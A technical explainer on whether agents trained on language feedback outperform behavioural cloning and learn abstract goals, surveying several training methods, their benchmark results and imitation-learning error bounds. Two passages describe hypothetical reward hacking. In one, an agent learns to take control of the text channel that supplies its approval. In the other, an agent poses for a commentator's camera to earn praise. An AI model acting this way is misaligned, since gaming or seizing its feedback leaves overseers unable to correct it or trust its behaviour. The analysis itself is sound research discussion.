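# Testing whether an agent trained on language feedback outperforms behavioural cloning and reasons with abstract goals

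## The two claims and what would make each true

An agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step, receiving an observation and choosing an action at each step until the task ends. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines the choice. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task. In behavioural cloning (BC), someone who can already do the task records demonstrations, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The trained agent is called a clone. In training with language feedback, the agent makes its own attempts, and a person, a program or another model comments on them in words, such as "you let go of the key too early". The training procedure uses those comments to change the policy.

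The performance claim is that an agent trained on language feedback does the task better than a fair behavioural cloning baseline. The abstraction claim is that the agent's choices depend on an internal variable, such as a goal, that stays the same across many situations and action sequences. Either claim can be true without the other, so evidence for one gives little support to the other.

### A corridor with a red key

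For example, an agent might start at one end of a corridor that splits into a left arm and a right arm at the other end, with the task of picking up a red key. In every demonstration the key happens to be in the left arm, so the demonstrator always turns left. Both "turn left at the junction" and "reach the red key" fit every recorded step.

The BC objective cannot tell them apart either. Write h for the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, including its current observation. A policy is then a probability distribution over actions given the history, π(a | h), which is also how Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, define it. For N recorded steps, behavioural cloning looks for the network weights θ that minimise

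L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

where aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took after history hᵢ. This is the cross-entropy between the demonstrator's choices and the policy's predictions, estimated from the recordings. At the junction, a network that gives "left" a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.99 adds only 0.01. Nothing else about the network enters the formula. A network that computes "junction, therefore left" and a network that computes "the key is on the left, therefore left" can have exactly the same loss. They differ only on histories in which the key lies to the right, and the data contain none. Which of the two comes out of training depends on other things, such as the architecture and the starting weights.

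The objective also matters for the performance claim because the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the demonstrator's frequencies, mistakes included. If the demonstrator fumbles the key in one rollout out of five, a perfect clone does so at the same rate.

### What the performance claim says

Let J(π) be the average score of policy π over a fixed set of test tasks. The performance claim is that J is higher for the feedback-trained agent than for the clone. The comparison means little unless the two have the same data, compute, starting weights and test-time information, except for the factor under test. Beating a badly built clone is also not enough, because clones also fail by drifting into situations that no demonstration covers.

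The basic test of the performance claim withholds feedback while the agent acts, because an agent that still receives hints is a different system. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, makes a related distinction between methods that revise an output or keep verbal reflections for the next attempt, without changing the model's parameters, and methods that use the feedback in training. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), groups methods by when the agent uses language, whether as a grounding signal, as deliberative feedback or as a learning signal. Both claims here concern the learning signal. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) states that the aim of such training is for the policy to absorb the improvements so that it needs no feedback at inference time.

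An agent can pass that test without having a goal. In the corridor, comments about dropped keys might cut fumbles from one rollout in five to one in twenty, raising success from 80% to 95%. The gain is real and the comparison may be fair, but the agent has only learned to avoid a mistake, and it can still turn left at every junction, whether or not there is a key there.

The reverse also happens. Suppose the demonstrator had fetched the key from both arms, by various routes. The best way to predict the next action would then be to track where the key is, so minimising BC loss favours a network that does this. A clone of a purposeful demonstrator can therefore learn a goal, and an agent with the same goal then has no advantage over it.

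| | Choices depend on where the key is | Choices do not depend on where the key is |
|---|---|---|
| **Beats the fair clone** | The agent goes to whichever arm holds the key; the clone always turns left, and the test tasks use both arms. | Both always turn left, but the agent has stopped fumbling the key. |
| **Does not beat the fair clone** | The demonstrations covered both arms, so the clone also heads for the key, and the scores tie. | Both always turn left and both fumble equally often. |

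The abstraction claim can be true even if the agent's goal is the wrong one. An agent in the lower left cell could consistently pursue a red key in a task that awards points for a blue key, and score worse than a clone with no goal.

### What counts as using an abstraction

In reinforcement learning, where agents are trained by reward, a state abstraction treats certain configurations of the environment as similar by grouping them or giving them shared features (*The Value of Abstraction*). Formally, it is a map φ that sends many detailed states to one abstract state. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action.

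The standard classification comes from Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. The same three researchers summarise it in a short companion paper (Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*), where the five types differ in what the map has to preserve:

- the one-step model, that is, the rewards and transitions;
- the value of each action under every policy;
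- the value of each action under the optimal policy;
- the best action and its value;
- the best action alone.

The strictest type is still in use. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates its condition that two states may share an abstract state only if they produce the same observations and, for every action, lead to the same distribution over abstract states. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the coarsest type as grouping states by their optimal action.

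That coarsest type is the closest formal analogue of a copied action, since it groups all the "turn left" situations together. Walsh and colleagues show how it can fail in a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The map that preserves the optimal action values needs X, Y and the colour. The map that preserves the best action and its value needs X and Y, and the map that preserves only the best action needs only X. When they carry these maps over to new tasks of the same family, planning on X alone gives a suboptimal policy, while the other two maps remain safe. States with the same best action can differ in how much that action is worth, and a planner given only the merged state can't account for the difference. The result shows that "which action is right here" can be too little information to carry to a new task, even where it suffices in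 the old one. But it concerns planners working on a simplified task, so it doesn't prove that clones generalise badly.

All five types describe what is relevant in a *task*. The abstraction claim is about what a trained *policy* responds to, and for that Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply the useful definition. For a given φ they consider the set of policies that behave identically wherever φ is identical:

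if φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), then π(a | x₁) = π(a | x₂) for every action a.

Their x is a state, but for the corridor it should be a history, because the current observation may not be enough. If the agent can see the key from the foot of the corridor but not from the junction, it has to remember at the junction what it saw earlier. Allen and colleagues give a four-state example of the same problem. After two states are merged, the next abstract state can be predicted only with probability 0.5, although one more step of history would make it certain.

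So let φ map histories to a much smaller set of variables, many histories to one value, and let d(h) stand for the local detail needed to carry out a move, such as the agent's position and heading. A policy uses the abstraction if its choices have the form

π(a | h) = f(a, φ(h), d(h))

and if changing φ(h) while d(h) stays fixed changes the choice in at least some situations. In the corridor, φ(h) could be the pair "which side the red key is on, and whether the agent holds it".

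Requiring φ to make a difference excludes policies that ignore it, such as one that always turns left, which would otherwise satisfy the equation trivially. If d(h) could contain the whole history, every policy would pass, so the investigator has to fix the contents of d in advance and leave out the key's location. One value of φ must also go with different actions in different places. Otherwise φ could be the policy's own output, and "about to turn left" would count as an abstract feature. With the key on the left, for example, an agent that uses φ walks forward in the corridor, turns left at the junction, and turns round if it has strayed into the right arm.

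No trained network will meet the equation exactly, because stray details always shift its probabilities a little. In practice, the claim has to be that φ accounts for most of the variation in the choices that matter, within a stated tolerance. φ might be found in the network's internal features, which can be read as a state abstraction, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* suggests, with the layers after them computing values from it.

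### Actions, subgoals and goals

Abstraction is a matter of degree, so the claim should specify how abstract the goals are. "Turn left" is a surface action. "Get to the end of the left arm" is a subgoal. It still applies if a crate blocks the usual path and the agent has to go round, but it leads the agent to the wrong place if someone moves the key. "Hold the red key" is a goal that applies in both cases, though it becomes a subgoal if the key opens a door. The demonstrations may also leave the goal ambiguous. If the only key in them is red and nothing else is red, then "hold any key" and "hold anything red" fit the data equally well.

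Amir and colleagues formalise the goal level. They define a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. This ordering groups equally good distributions into classes, and those classes are the states that matter for the goal. In the simple case where the ordering applies to single rollouts and the goal is only to have the key, every rollout that ends with the agent holding the key belongs to the same class, regardless of the turns or number of steps it took. The same rollout can belong to a different class under a different goal.

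They applied the idea to rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into a left or a right well for sugar water. The score they fitted to each rat had three weights, for preferring large amounts to small ones, short delays to long ones, and right pokes to left ones. The first two concern outcomes, while the third concerns only the movement itself. The fitted weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random. This comparison is needed because the fitting procedure returns a best "goal" for any set of choices, even random ones. Even a goal that describes behaviour well may not be one that the animal or the network represents.

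### Why language was expected to help

A reward alone in the corridor has the same ambiguity as the demonstrations, because an agent that gets a point for success can't tell whether the point was for turning left or for finding the key. The comment "good, you found the red key" resolves this ambiguity, at least for a system that already connects those words with keys.

Charlie Steiner, who has written about how machines might learn human values, worked out a version of this hope in some detail. He was concerned with alien concepts, where a system matches all its training examples but generalises in a way nobody intended because it represents them differently from how people do. For example, an image classifier that recognises dogs by the texture of their fur goes wrong on a hairless dog. In the corridor example, "turn left" is like the fur texture, in that it fits the training examples but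 isn't the intended concept.

He proposed mapping text and the world into one latent space. One encoder turns sensory input into a vector, another turns sentences into vectors in the same space, and decoders convert vectors back into sensory data or text. The model trains on sensory data alone, on text alone, and on some paired examples; sharing the space should reduce the number of pairs it needs. Words are then linked to the model's representation of the world's state rather than to raw pixels. A sentence describing a desired outcome specifies a direction in the space, and the agent chooses actions that move the world's state in that direction. If this worked, "the agent holds the red key" would map close to the vectors for all the situations in which the agent holds the red key, from either arm. The abstraction claim requires this kind of many-to-one map.

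Steiner presented the scheme as a post-mortem. He worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once something optimises for it. An agent that searches hard for states that score well on "human values satisfied" may find the ones where the learned concept fails. He also thought the scheme might handle everyday inferences, such as what follows from someone wanting to go to the gym, without modelling people the way they would want to be modelled. Finally, the scheme relied on the hope that small errors in the chosen direction would not ruin the result.

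A reader objected more directly that if training pairs situations with text such as "you did what we wanted", the agent may learn to bring about the text instead of the outcome, and the surest way to do that is to take control of the channel through which the text arrives. Better wording doesn't help, since the agent can obtain that wording in the same way. Steiner accepted that this was serious and agreed that the most accurate way to predict the paired text is to model the keyboard that produces it. His partial answer was that training on unpaired data counteracts this, because in the patterns that language and the world share, a hijacked text channel resembles the sentences people would use to describe one, and not "human values are highly satisfied". But he conceded that with unlimited computation, a model trained on unpaired data would discover the physical channel as well. Neither side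 had experimental evidence, so the exchange shows that the problem is possible, but not how often it occurs.

The abstraction claim has to specify which goal the agent has, because an agent could learn an abstract goal other than the intended one. Suppose the commentator watches the corridor through a camera over the left arm and writes "well done, you have the key" whenever the agent bends down there. An agent trained on those comments could learn to bend down in view of the camera, by any route and from any starting point. Its choices would then depend on whether approval is about to follow, a variable that holds steady across many action sequences. That is an abstract goal by the definition above, so it would be true that the agent "has goals", even though its goal isn't the red key.

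## How language feedback changes a policy, and what the agent could be copying

A comment can help an agent that later acts without comments only if training stores something from the comment in the network's weights. That may be the comment's point, a corrected action, a finished solution or just the comment's phrasing. The training method determines which of these the agent could be copying.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* orders the ways of training on language feedback by how much of the wording remains when the weights change. At one end, the comment itself goes into the training data. Next, comments only decide which rollouts to keep. Then they are reduced to a score for each step of reasoning, and finally to a preference for one answer over another. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate how such reduction loses information in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal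 Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, where a comment that an answer is redundant but correct and a comment that an answer is compact but full of typos could both become a reward of 0.8.

That order reflects how much language goes into training. A comparison with a behavioural clone depends more on what the update makes the policy produce and where that output came from.

Most of these methods train language models. For a language model, an action is choosing the next token (a word or part of one), the history is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and a rollout is a complete answer. Below, x is the task prompt, y is the first attempt, c is the comment on it, and y′ is a second attempt made with the comment in the prompt.

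### Imitating the revised answer

Scheurer and colleagues introduced imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) in 2023. The model attempts an answer and receives a comment on it, and a person or a model writes an improved answer that takes the comment into account. The original model then trains on pairs of prompts and improved answers, without the comments. The loss is the same as in behavioural cloning, with improved answers in place of the demonstrator's actions. At test time, the model needs only the prompt.

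In the corridor, suppose the key is in the right arm and the agent turns left. After the comment "the key was on the right", the revised rollout turns right. Enough of these revisions produce a dataset that covers both arms, and a policy trained on it will outperform a clone of the left-only demonstrations. But the demonstrator could have produced the same data by fetching the key from the right arm a few times. The agent trained on revisions is itself a clone, so saying it beats cloning means only that it beats cloning of the original demonstrations. The same is true of Language Feedback Models, which use feedback to choose which steps to imitate.

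Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) included a baseline of this type in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They put feedback on failed attempts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and kept the new answers that succeeded. They then trained the model to give those answers without the feedback, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual name for behavioural cloning in work on language models. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems, this imitation of revised answers raised accuracy from 27.9% to 42.7%. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, did about as well, reaching 41.2%.

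### Weighting second attempts by their score

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, study a setting they call RLTF, in which the model gets comments during training and none at test time. In their self-distillation method, RLTF-SD, the policy answers x, receives c, and answers again with x, y and c in its prompt. The update then changes the probability of the second answer given x *alone*, in the direction

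A(y′) ∇_θ log π_θ(y′ | x), where A(y′) = R(y′) − b

R(y′) is the second answer's reward, and b is the average reward of the first answers to the same problem. If three of eight first answers were right, b is 0.375. A right second answer then has a weight of 0.625, and a wrong one has a weight of −0.375, so training makes the policy less likely to produce the wrong answer. Without b, right answers have a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the method only imitates correct revisions, as ILF does.

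The usual choice for b would be the average reward of the second answers, but this removes the signal when the comments work best. If each second answer has a 95% chance of being right and the model writes eight, there is about a 66% chance that all eight are right. In that case every weight is zero, even if most of the first answers were wrong.

Strictly, the update should also correct for y′ having been generated from a prompt that included the comment. Song and colleagues omit this correction, accepting some bias, because the ratios it requires vary greatly over long answers and made training unstable.

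The content of the comments determines what the policy could be copying. In these experiments the learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the commentator was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. If a comment reveals the solution, the learner's second answer can repeat it, and the small model ends up imitating the large one. To rule this out, an investigator needs to compare the policy with a clone trained on answers the large model wrote itself.

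### Predicting the comment

RLTF-FM, the second method from Song and colleagues, extends ordinary reinforcement learning by also training the policy to predict the commentator's critique c, given the task x and an attempt y. The extra loss is −log π_θ(c | x, y), computed with the policy prompted to write a critique. At test time the policy answers x directly, although it can also critique and revise its own attempts.

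This loss doesn't show the policy a better answer, so it's less obvious why it should help. The proposed explanation is that comments train the network's internal features where rewards provide little signal. If the model solves a fraction ε of the problems, estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of 1/ε rollouts, or about a thousand at a success rate of 0.1%, whereas a comment can be informative after every failure. The supporting proof assumes a fixed set of rollouts and a simplified policy, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for a full language model. *MulFeRL* (2026) addresses the same shortage of successes by concentrating comments on problems where every attempt failed, and it rewards only progress that an automatic checker confirms.

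RLTF-FM is relevant to the abstraction claim because a network has to track where the key was to predict "the key was on the right", and the claim is about this kind of variable. But the network might use that variable only for writing critiques and still turn left at the junction. It might also learn little more than the commentator's stock phrases.

Song and colleagues tested both methods on logic puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, and scored the first answer, which was written without feedback. The table gives accuracies from 0 to 1, except for LitBench, a story-writing test scored from 1 to 10. "Two attempts" means GRPO trained on both the first answer and the one written after feedback.

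| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (trained on DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

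The gains are large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. In Binary Matrix, two-attempt GRPO nearly closed the gap without either of the new losses. Feedback Descent, another baseline that revises text without changing weights, scored 8.25 on LitBench but 0.055 or less on the puzzles.

None of these baselines was trained by cloning demonstrations, so the results don't test the performance claim as section one defined it. The closest test is a separate comparison in which RLTF-SD beat imitation of correct second answers on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. On both tasks, RLTF-SD did worse when it received only a verdict of correct or incorrect on the previous answer instead of a comment, which suggests that the content of the comments mattered as well as the chance to try again.

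### Rescoring the original answer

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method Hübotter and colleagues propose, doesn't need a second answer at all. The model writes y and receives feedback. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, acts as a teacher. It goes through the *original* answer token by token and gives a new probability for each possible next token. The model without the feedback is the student, and training minimises

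L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[π_θ(· | x, c, y_<t)] )

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how much two distributions differ. The stop-gradient keeps the teacher fixed while the student moves towards it. Only the student is used at test time.

Each possible action gets its own weight, the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose the student turns left at the junction with probability 0.8, and the teacher, given the comment "the key was on the right", turns left with probability 0.2. "Left" then gets a weight of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and "right" gets +1.39. The comment barely changes the probability of walking forward along the corridor, so that action's weight is close to zero. GRPO would give every step of the failed rollout the same negative weight, including the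 walk along the corridor.

On LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 42.7% for the SFT baseline. It matched GRPO's final accuracy using a quarter as many generated answers. The training feedback came from public unit tests and the final score from private ones, but the public tests were a random half of the private ones. The scores therefore partly measure success on tests the model had trained against. This doesn't explain the ranking, because every method had the same advantage.

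The feedback was also more than error messages. If another attempt in the same batch had solved the problem, the teacher's prompt could include that solution. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two ingredients in runs of 60 training steps:

- with the program's error output alone, the student reached 39.9%;
- with a solution alone, it reached 42.6%;
- with both available, it reached 48.3%.

Error output alone thus left the student slightly below GRPO's final score, although the runs may not be directly comparable. The model produced the solutions itself, so no information came from an expert, but a policy that imitates its own successful answers isn't learning from comments. On science questions and tool use, SDPO had only successful attempts to learn from and no textual feedback, yet it averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%. This result supports self-distillation but isn't evidence that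 language feedback helps.

The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. SDPO had only a slight advantage with small Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, explicitly link SDPO to imitation. DAgger is an older imitation algorithm in which the learner acts and an expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. SDPO has the same structure, with the feedback-informed model as the expert. Unlike cloning, it trains on situations the learner itself reached, with labels from the feedback-informed model instead of a demonstrator. If SDPO beats a clone of fixed demonstrations, the advantage could come entirely from practising on its own mistakes, which a clone with DAgger-style labels would also do.

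### Does the teacher keep improving?

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, object that SDPO never trains its teacher to interpret feedback. As the student absorbs easy corrections, adding a comment to the teacher's prompt changes the teacher's output less and less, and the student runs out of things to learn. In their SDPO runs, the gap between the teacher's scores for right and wrong answers shrank during training.

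They call this teacher fixed, but Hübotter and colleagues let its weights slowly follow the student's, and its accuracy rose during training. A teacher frozen at its initial weights reached a best score of 48.8%, and two slowly updated versions reached 49.3% and 50.6%. When the teacher used the student's current weights, training became unstable and the best score was 36.1%. The objection is therefore that no objective trains the teacher to read comments well, which applies even if its weights change.

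Variational policy distillation (VPD) adds such an objective. In one step, it trains the teacher to give successful answers a high value, and failed ones a low value, of

r(y) = β log[ q(y | x, c) / π(y | x) ]

where q is the teacher, π is the student and β sets the scale. In the other step, the student learns from the improved teacher much as in SDPO. The two share one network and differ only in their prompts. On LiveCodeBench, VPD reached 49.62%, against 47.33% for SDPO. Since VPD also learns from whether answers were right, the difference might have come from the reward. But simply adding GRPO's reward signal to SDPO gave only 47.52%.

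In the same experiments, GRPO scored 45.61%, 1.7 points below SDPO. With the same base model, Hübotter and colleagues had found SDPO ahead by 7.6 points, and Agrawal and colleagues found it ahead by 6.2. Differences in how well each group tuned its baseline may account for much of this spread, so no single margin can be taken as the size of the effect.

Li and colleagues also report cases where feedback did worse than plain rewards. When they trained on difficult mathematics, or started from base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, SDPO collapsed. VPD delayed the collapse but still finished behind GRPO. They suspect that imprecise feedback reinforces wrong steps in a derivation, and that a base model can't interpret the feedback.

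### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Agrawal and colleagues found a different problem. An SDPO-style update can make the student worse even when the teacher is better than the student on average. They prove this with a choice among three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The following numbers, invented for illustration, show how it happens.

| Action | Student | Teacher | Student after an SDPO-style step | Student after a direct step |
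|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (1) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.150 |
| Mediocre (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.451 |
| Bad (0) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.399 |
| **Average reward** | **0.35** | **0.605** | **0.34** | **0.376** |

The idealised update multiplies each probability by (teacher/student)^η, here with a step size η of 0.1, and rescales the results to sum to one. The mediocre action loses a third of its weight because the teacher almost never chooses it. Rescaling divides that probability between the other two actions in proportion to their current weights, so most of it goes to the bad action, which has far more weight than the excellent one. The bad action therefore becomes more likely, even though the teacher gives it a slightly lower probability than the student does. In general, the update helps only if the actions that the student chooses more often than the teacher does tend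 to have low rewards.

If the teacher stayed fixed, repeated steps would eventually bring the student to the teacher's policy, so the loss in this example is temporary. In real training, however, the teacher changes and the number of steps is limited.

Their alternative, DistIL, minimises −Σ π_T(a | h) log π_θ(a | h) over the situations the student reaches, where π_T is the teacher. In the idealised case, this moves every probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's, as in the last column. The guarantee of improvement requires a teacher better than the student and holds for small steps over a fixed distribution of situations. DistIL also accounts for how early actions affect later disagreements between student and teacher, which SDPO's update ignores. In a two-step example from the same paper, ignoring this effect leaves the average reward at 1/3 instead of 2/5.

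One DistIL experiment comes close to testing the performance claim. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 738 mathematics problems so hard that GRPO learned nothing from them, and gave the teacher the reference solution as feedback. DistIL raised the model's score on the AIME 2025 competition problems from 50.3% to 55.3%, while SFT, the behavioural cloning baseline, lowered it to 43.1%. But the feedback was a worked solution, not a comment, and a clone that scores below the original model is a weak baseline.

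### Conditioning on praise

The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues keeps the comment in the prompt. A reference policy answers, a commentator responds, and training maximises log π_θ(y | x, c), the probability of the answer given the task and the comment it went on to receive. Bad answers stay in the data, labelled with their criticism. With enough data, the policy approaches

P(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

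where p(c | x, y) is the probability that the commentator responds to y with c. At test time the user puts a favourable comment in the prompt, and the policy produces answers that tend to receive such comments. In a second stage the policy generates answers under favourable comments, collects new feedback on them and trains again.

Suppose the reference agent gets the key in 20% of its rollouts, and the commentator praises 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Conditioning on praise raises the success rate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. But it also makes any other behaviour that earns praise more likely. If the commentator watches through the camera from the previous section, bending down in view of the camera earns as much praise as holding the key.

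The praise in the test prompt isn't a response to the current attempt, so it gives no hints about the task, but a matched baseline should still get an equivalent phrase. Luo and colleagues liken SFT to behavioural cloning and their own method to inverse dynamics (working out the action from its result). Their method nevertheless uses the same kind of maximum likelihood training on recorded answers, with an extra input. In their pilot experiments, it matched or beat GRPO and a form of SFT that imitates only answers passing a filter. The comparison with filtered SFT is more informative, because filtered SFT copies good answers without using the words of the feedback. FOSSIL, an imitation-trained agent, also takes comments as input. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on full comments may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong.

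### Advice from "move left" to a subgoal

In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins et al., 2021), the agent receives advice while it is acting. It first learns to follow simple advice, such as a direction to move in, and can then use that skill to learn to follow more abstract advice, such as a subgoal. Finally, a policy that receives no advice learns to reproduce the advised behaviour.

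How much the agent copies depends on how specific the advice is. If the adviser says "move left" or "move right" at every step, the adviser is choosing the actions, and the final policy is a clone of the adviser. With "go to the end of the right arm", the agent has to find its own way there, but the adviser has still worked out where the key is. Only advice such as "get the red key" leaves the agent to work that out. An experiment that mixes these levels of advice can't show what the policy learned from each, so each level needs its own comparison.

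In the table, "leak" means anything besides the comment's meaning that could produce the gain.

| Route | What the policy learns to produce | What could leak | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | Revised answers | Corrected actions, and coverage of new situations | A clone with extra demonstrations of the same situations |
| RLTF-SD | Second answers, weighted by reward | Solutions given away in comments by a stronger model | A clone of the commentator's own answers; second attempts after "correct" or "incorrect" only |
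| SDPO, VPD and DistIL | The token choices of a teacher with feedback in its prompt | Solutions in the teacher's prompt, and practice on the agent's own mistakes | A clone of the same solutions; a clone with DAgger-style labels; error output without solutions |
| RLTF-FM | The comment, alongside rewarded answers | The critique's wording, without any effect on action | The same reward training without comment prediction, and with comments from other attempts |
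| Feedback-conditional policy | Answers that tend to receive a given comment | Good answers already in the data, and whatever else earns praise | SFT on the approved answers, with an equivalent phrase in the prompt |
| Advice distillation | Behaviour under advice | The adviser's choice of actions or subgoals | A clone of the adviser's demonstrations, with a separate test for each level of advice |

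## Building a fair behavioural cloning baseline

A clone trains only on situations that the demonstrator reached. Once it acts on its own, a single mistake can take it somewhere no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. In the corridor, a clone might hit the wall just before the junction. The demonstrator never touched the wall, so no recorded step shows how to back away from it, and the clone may keep pushing forward until time runs out.

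An agent that trains on its own attempts runs into the wall during training, so it can beat the clone just because it has learned to back away. A few demonstrations that start at the wall might have taught the clone the same thing. A fair baseline has to rule out explanations like this.

### Why small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound until the clone's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, also called the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the clone disagrees with the demonstrator in the situations the *demonstrator* reaches. If C is the expected total cost, then

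C(clone) ≤ C(demonstrator) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and the other because a mistake can spoil all the remaining steps.

The bound is tight, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out. They cite a sequence prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes:

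T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

The formula describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to put it right. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it gives these values:

| Steps (T) | Mistakes if slips had no after-effects (Tε) | Expected mistakes | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
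| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |

The clone makes 3.7 times as many mistakes over 200 steps as over 100, although it is equally accurate in both cases on situations the demonstrator encountered.

Interactive imitation can do better. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches, trains each new policy on all the labels so far. Suppose the resulting policy disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the situations that *it* reaches, and that one wrong action costs at most u extra if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

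C(policy) ≤ C(expert) + uTε

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the gap grows in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping the key down a drain, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

### When cloning does not compound

The square isn't inherent to cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss in section one and the usual choice in practice. For a deterministic demonstrator and n demonstrations, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

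J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the range of the total score and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose between. The horizon appears only through R. If the task awards one point for success at the end, R is 1 and the length doesn't matter. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the gap grows linearly. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.5% of the score range, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. (A neural network has infinitely many settings, so a different measure of complexity has to replace the count.)

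The proof bounds the loss over whole rollouts instead of single steps. A clone loses nothing in a rollout where it never disagrees with the demonstrator, and at most R in any other, so the gap is at most R times the probability of at least one disagreement. This probability is the same whether the clone or the demonstrator is in control, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The shift to unfamiliar situations therefore adds no extra factor of T.

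The result holds only if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses the same weights at every step, as ordinary networks do. With a separate policy for each step, the error again grows with the square of the horizon. It can also do so when the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step earns reward, though the effect is smaller if no single action matters much. If the network can't represent the demonstrator's policy, the leftover error can again grow with the horizon. This could easily happen in practice, for example if the demonstrator sees a map that the clone doesn't.

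In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the gap between clone and expert stayed flat or shrank as the horizon grew. The gap widened in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex expert. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

They also prove that, under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on cloning for every class of policies. A clone that falls far behind may therefore have a fault in its set-up, such as too few demonstrations or missing observations. Interaction can still help in particular cases, including one that resembles learning from language feedback. In this case, the demonstrator behaves in a complicated, partly random way, but it is simple to tell which actions are good. A learner that finds out how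 good its own actions were may then need only a handful of episodes, while cloning and DAgger need a number that grows with the complexity of the demonstrator. Attaching the same information to the demonstrations doesn't help. The example is artificial, but it suggests how comments on an agent's attempts could beat cloning even if the agent has no goal.

### Baselines and the explanations they remove

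Each clone in this table gets something the feedback-trained agent had, or a plausible substitute. From the second row on, the clones all have the same starting weights, tuning and compute as the agent.

| What the clone gets | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The agent's demonstrations | The agent had more or better demonstrations. |
| Equal starting weights, tuning and compute | The agent started from a better network, or its developers worked harder on it. |
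| All the agent's extra rollouts | More experience of the tasks was enough. |
| A random selection of those rollouts, the same size as the selection made with feedback | Changing the amount of data, or its mix with the demonstrations, was enough. |
| Only the rollouts that completed the task | Knowing which attempts succeeded was enough. |
| Actions chosen by the feedback giver in situations the agent reached | The feedback giver knew how to do the task, and any way of passing this on would have worked. |
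| The demonstrator's reasoning as well as its actions | More information about the demonstrations was enough, without comments on the agent's attempts. |

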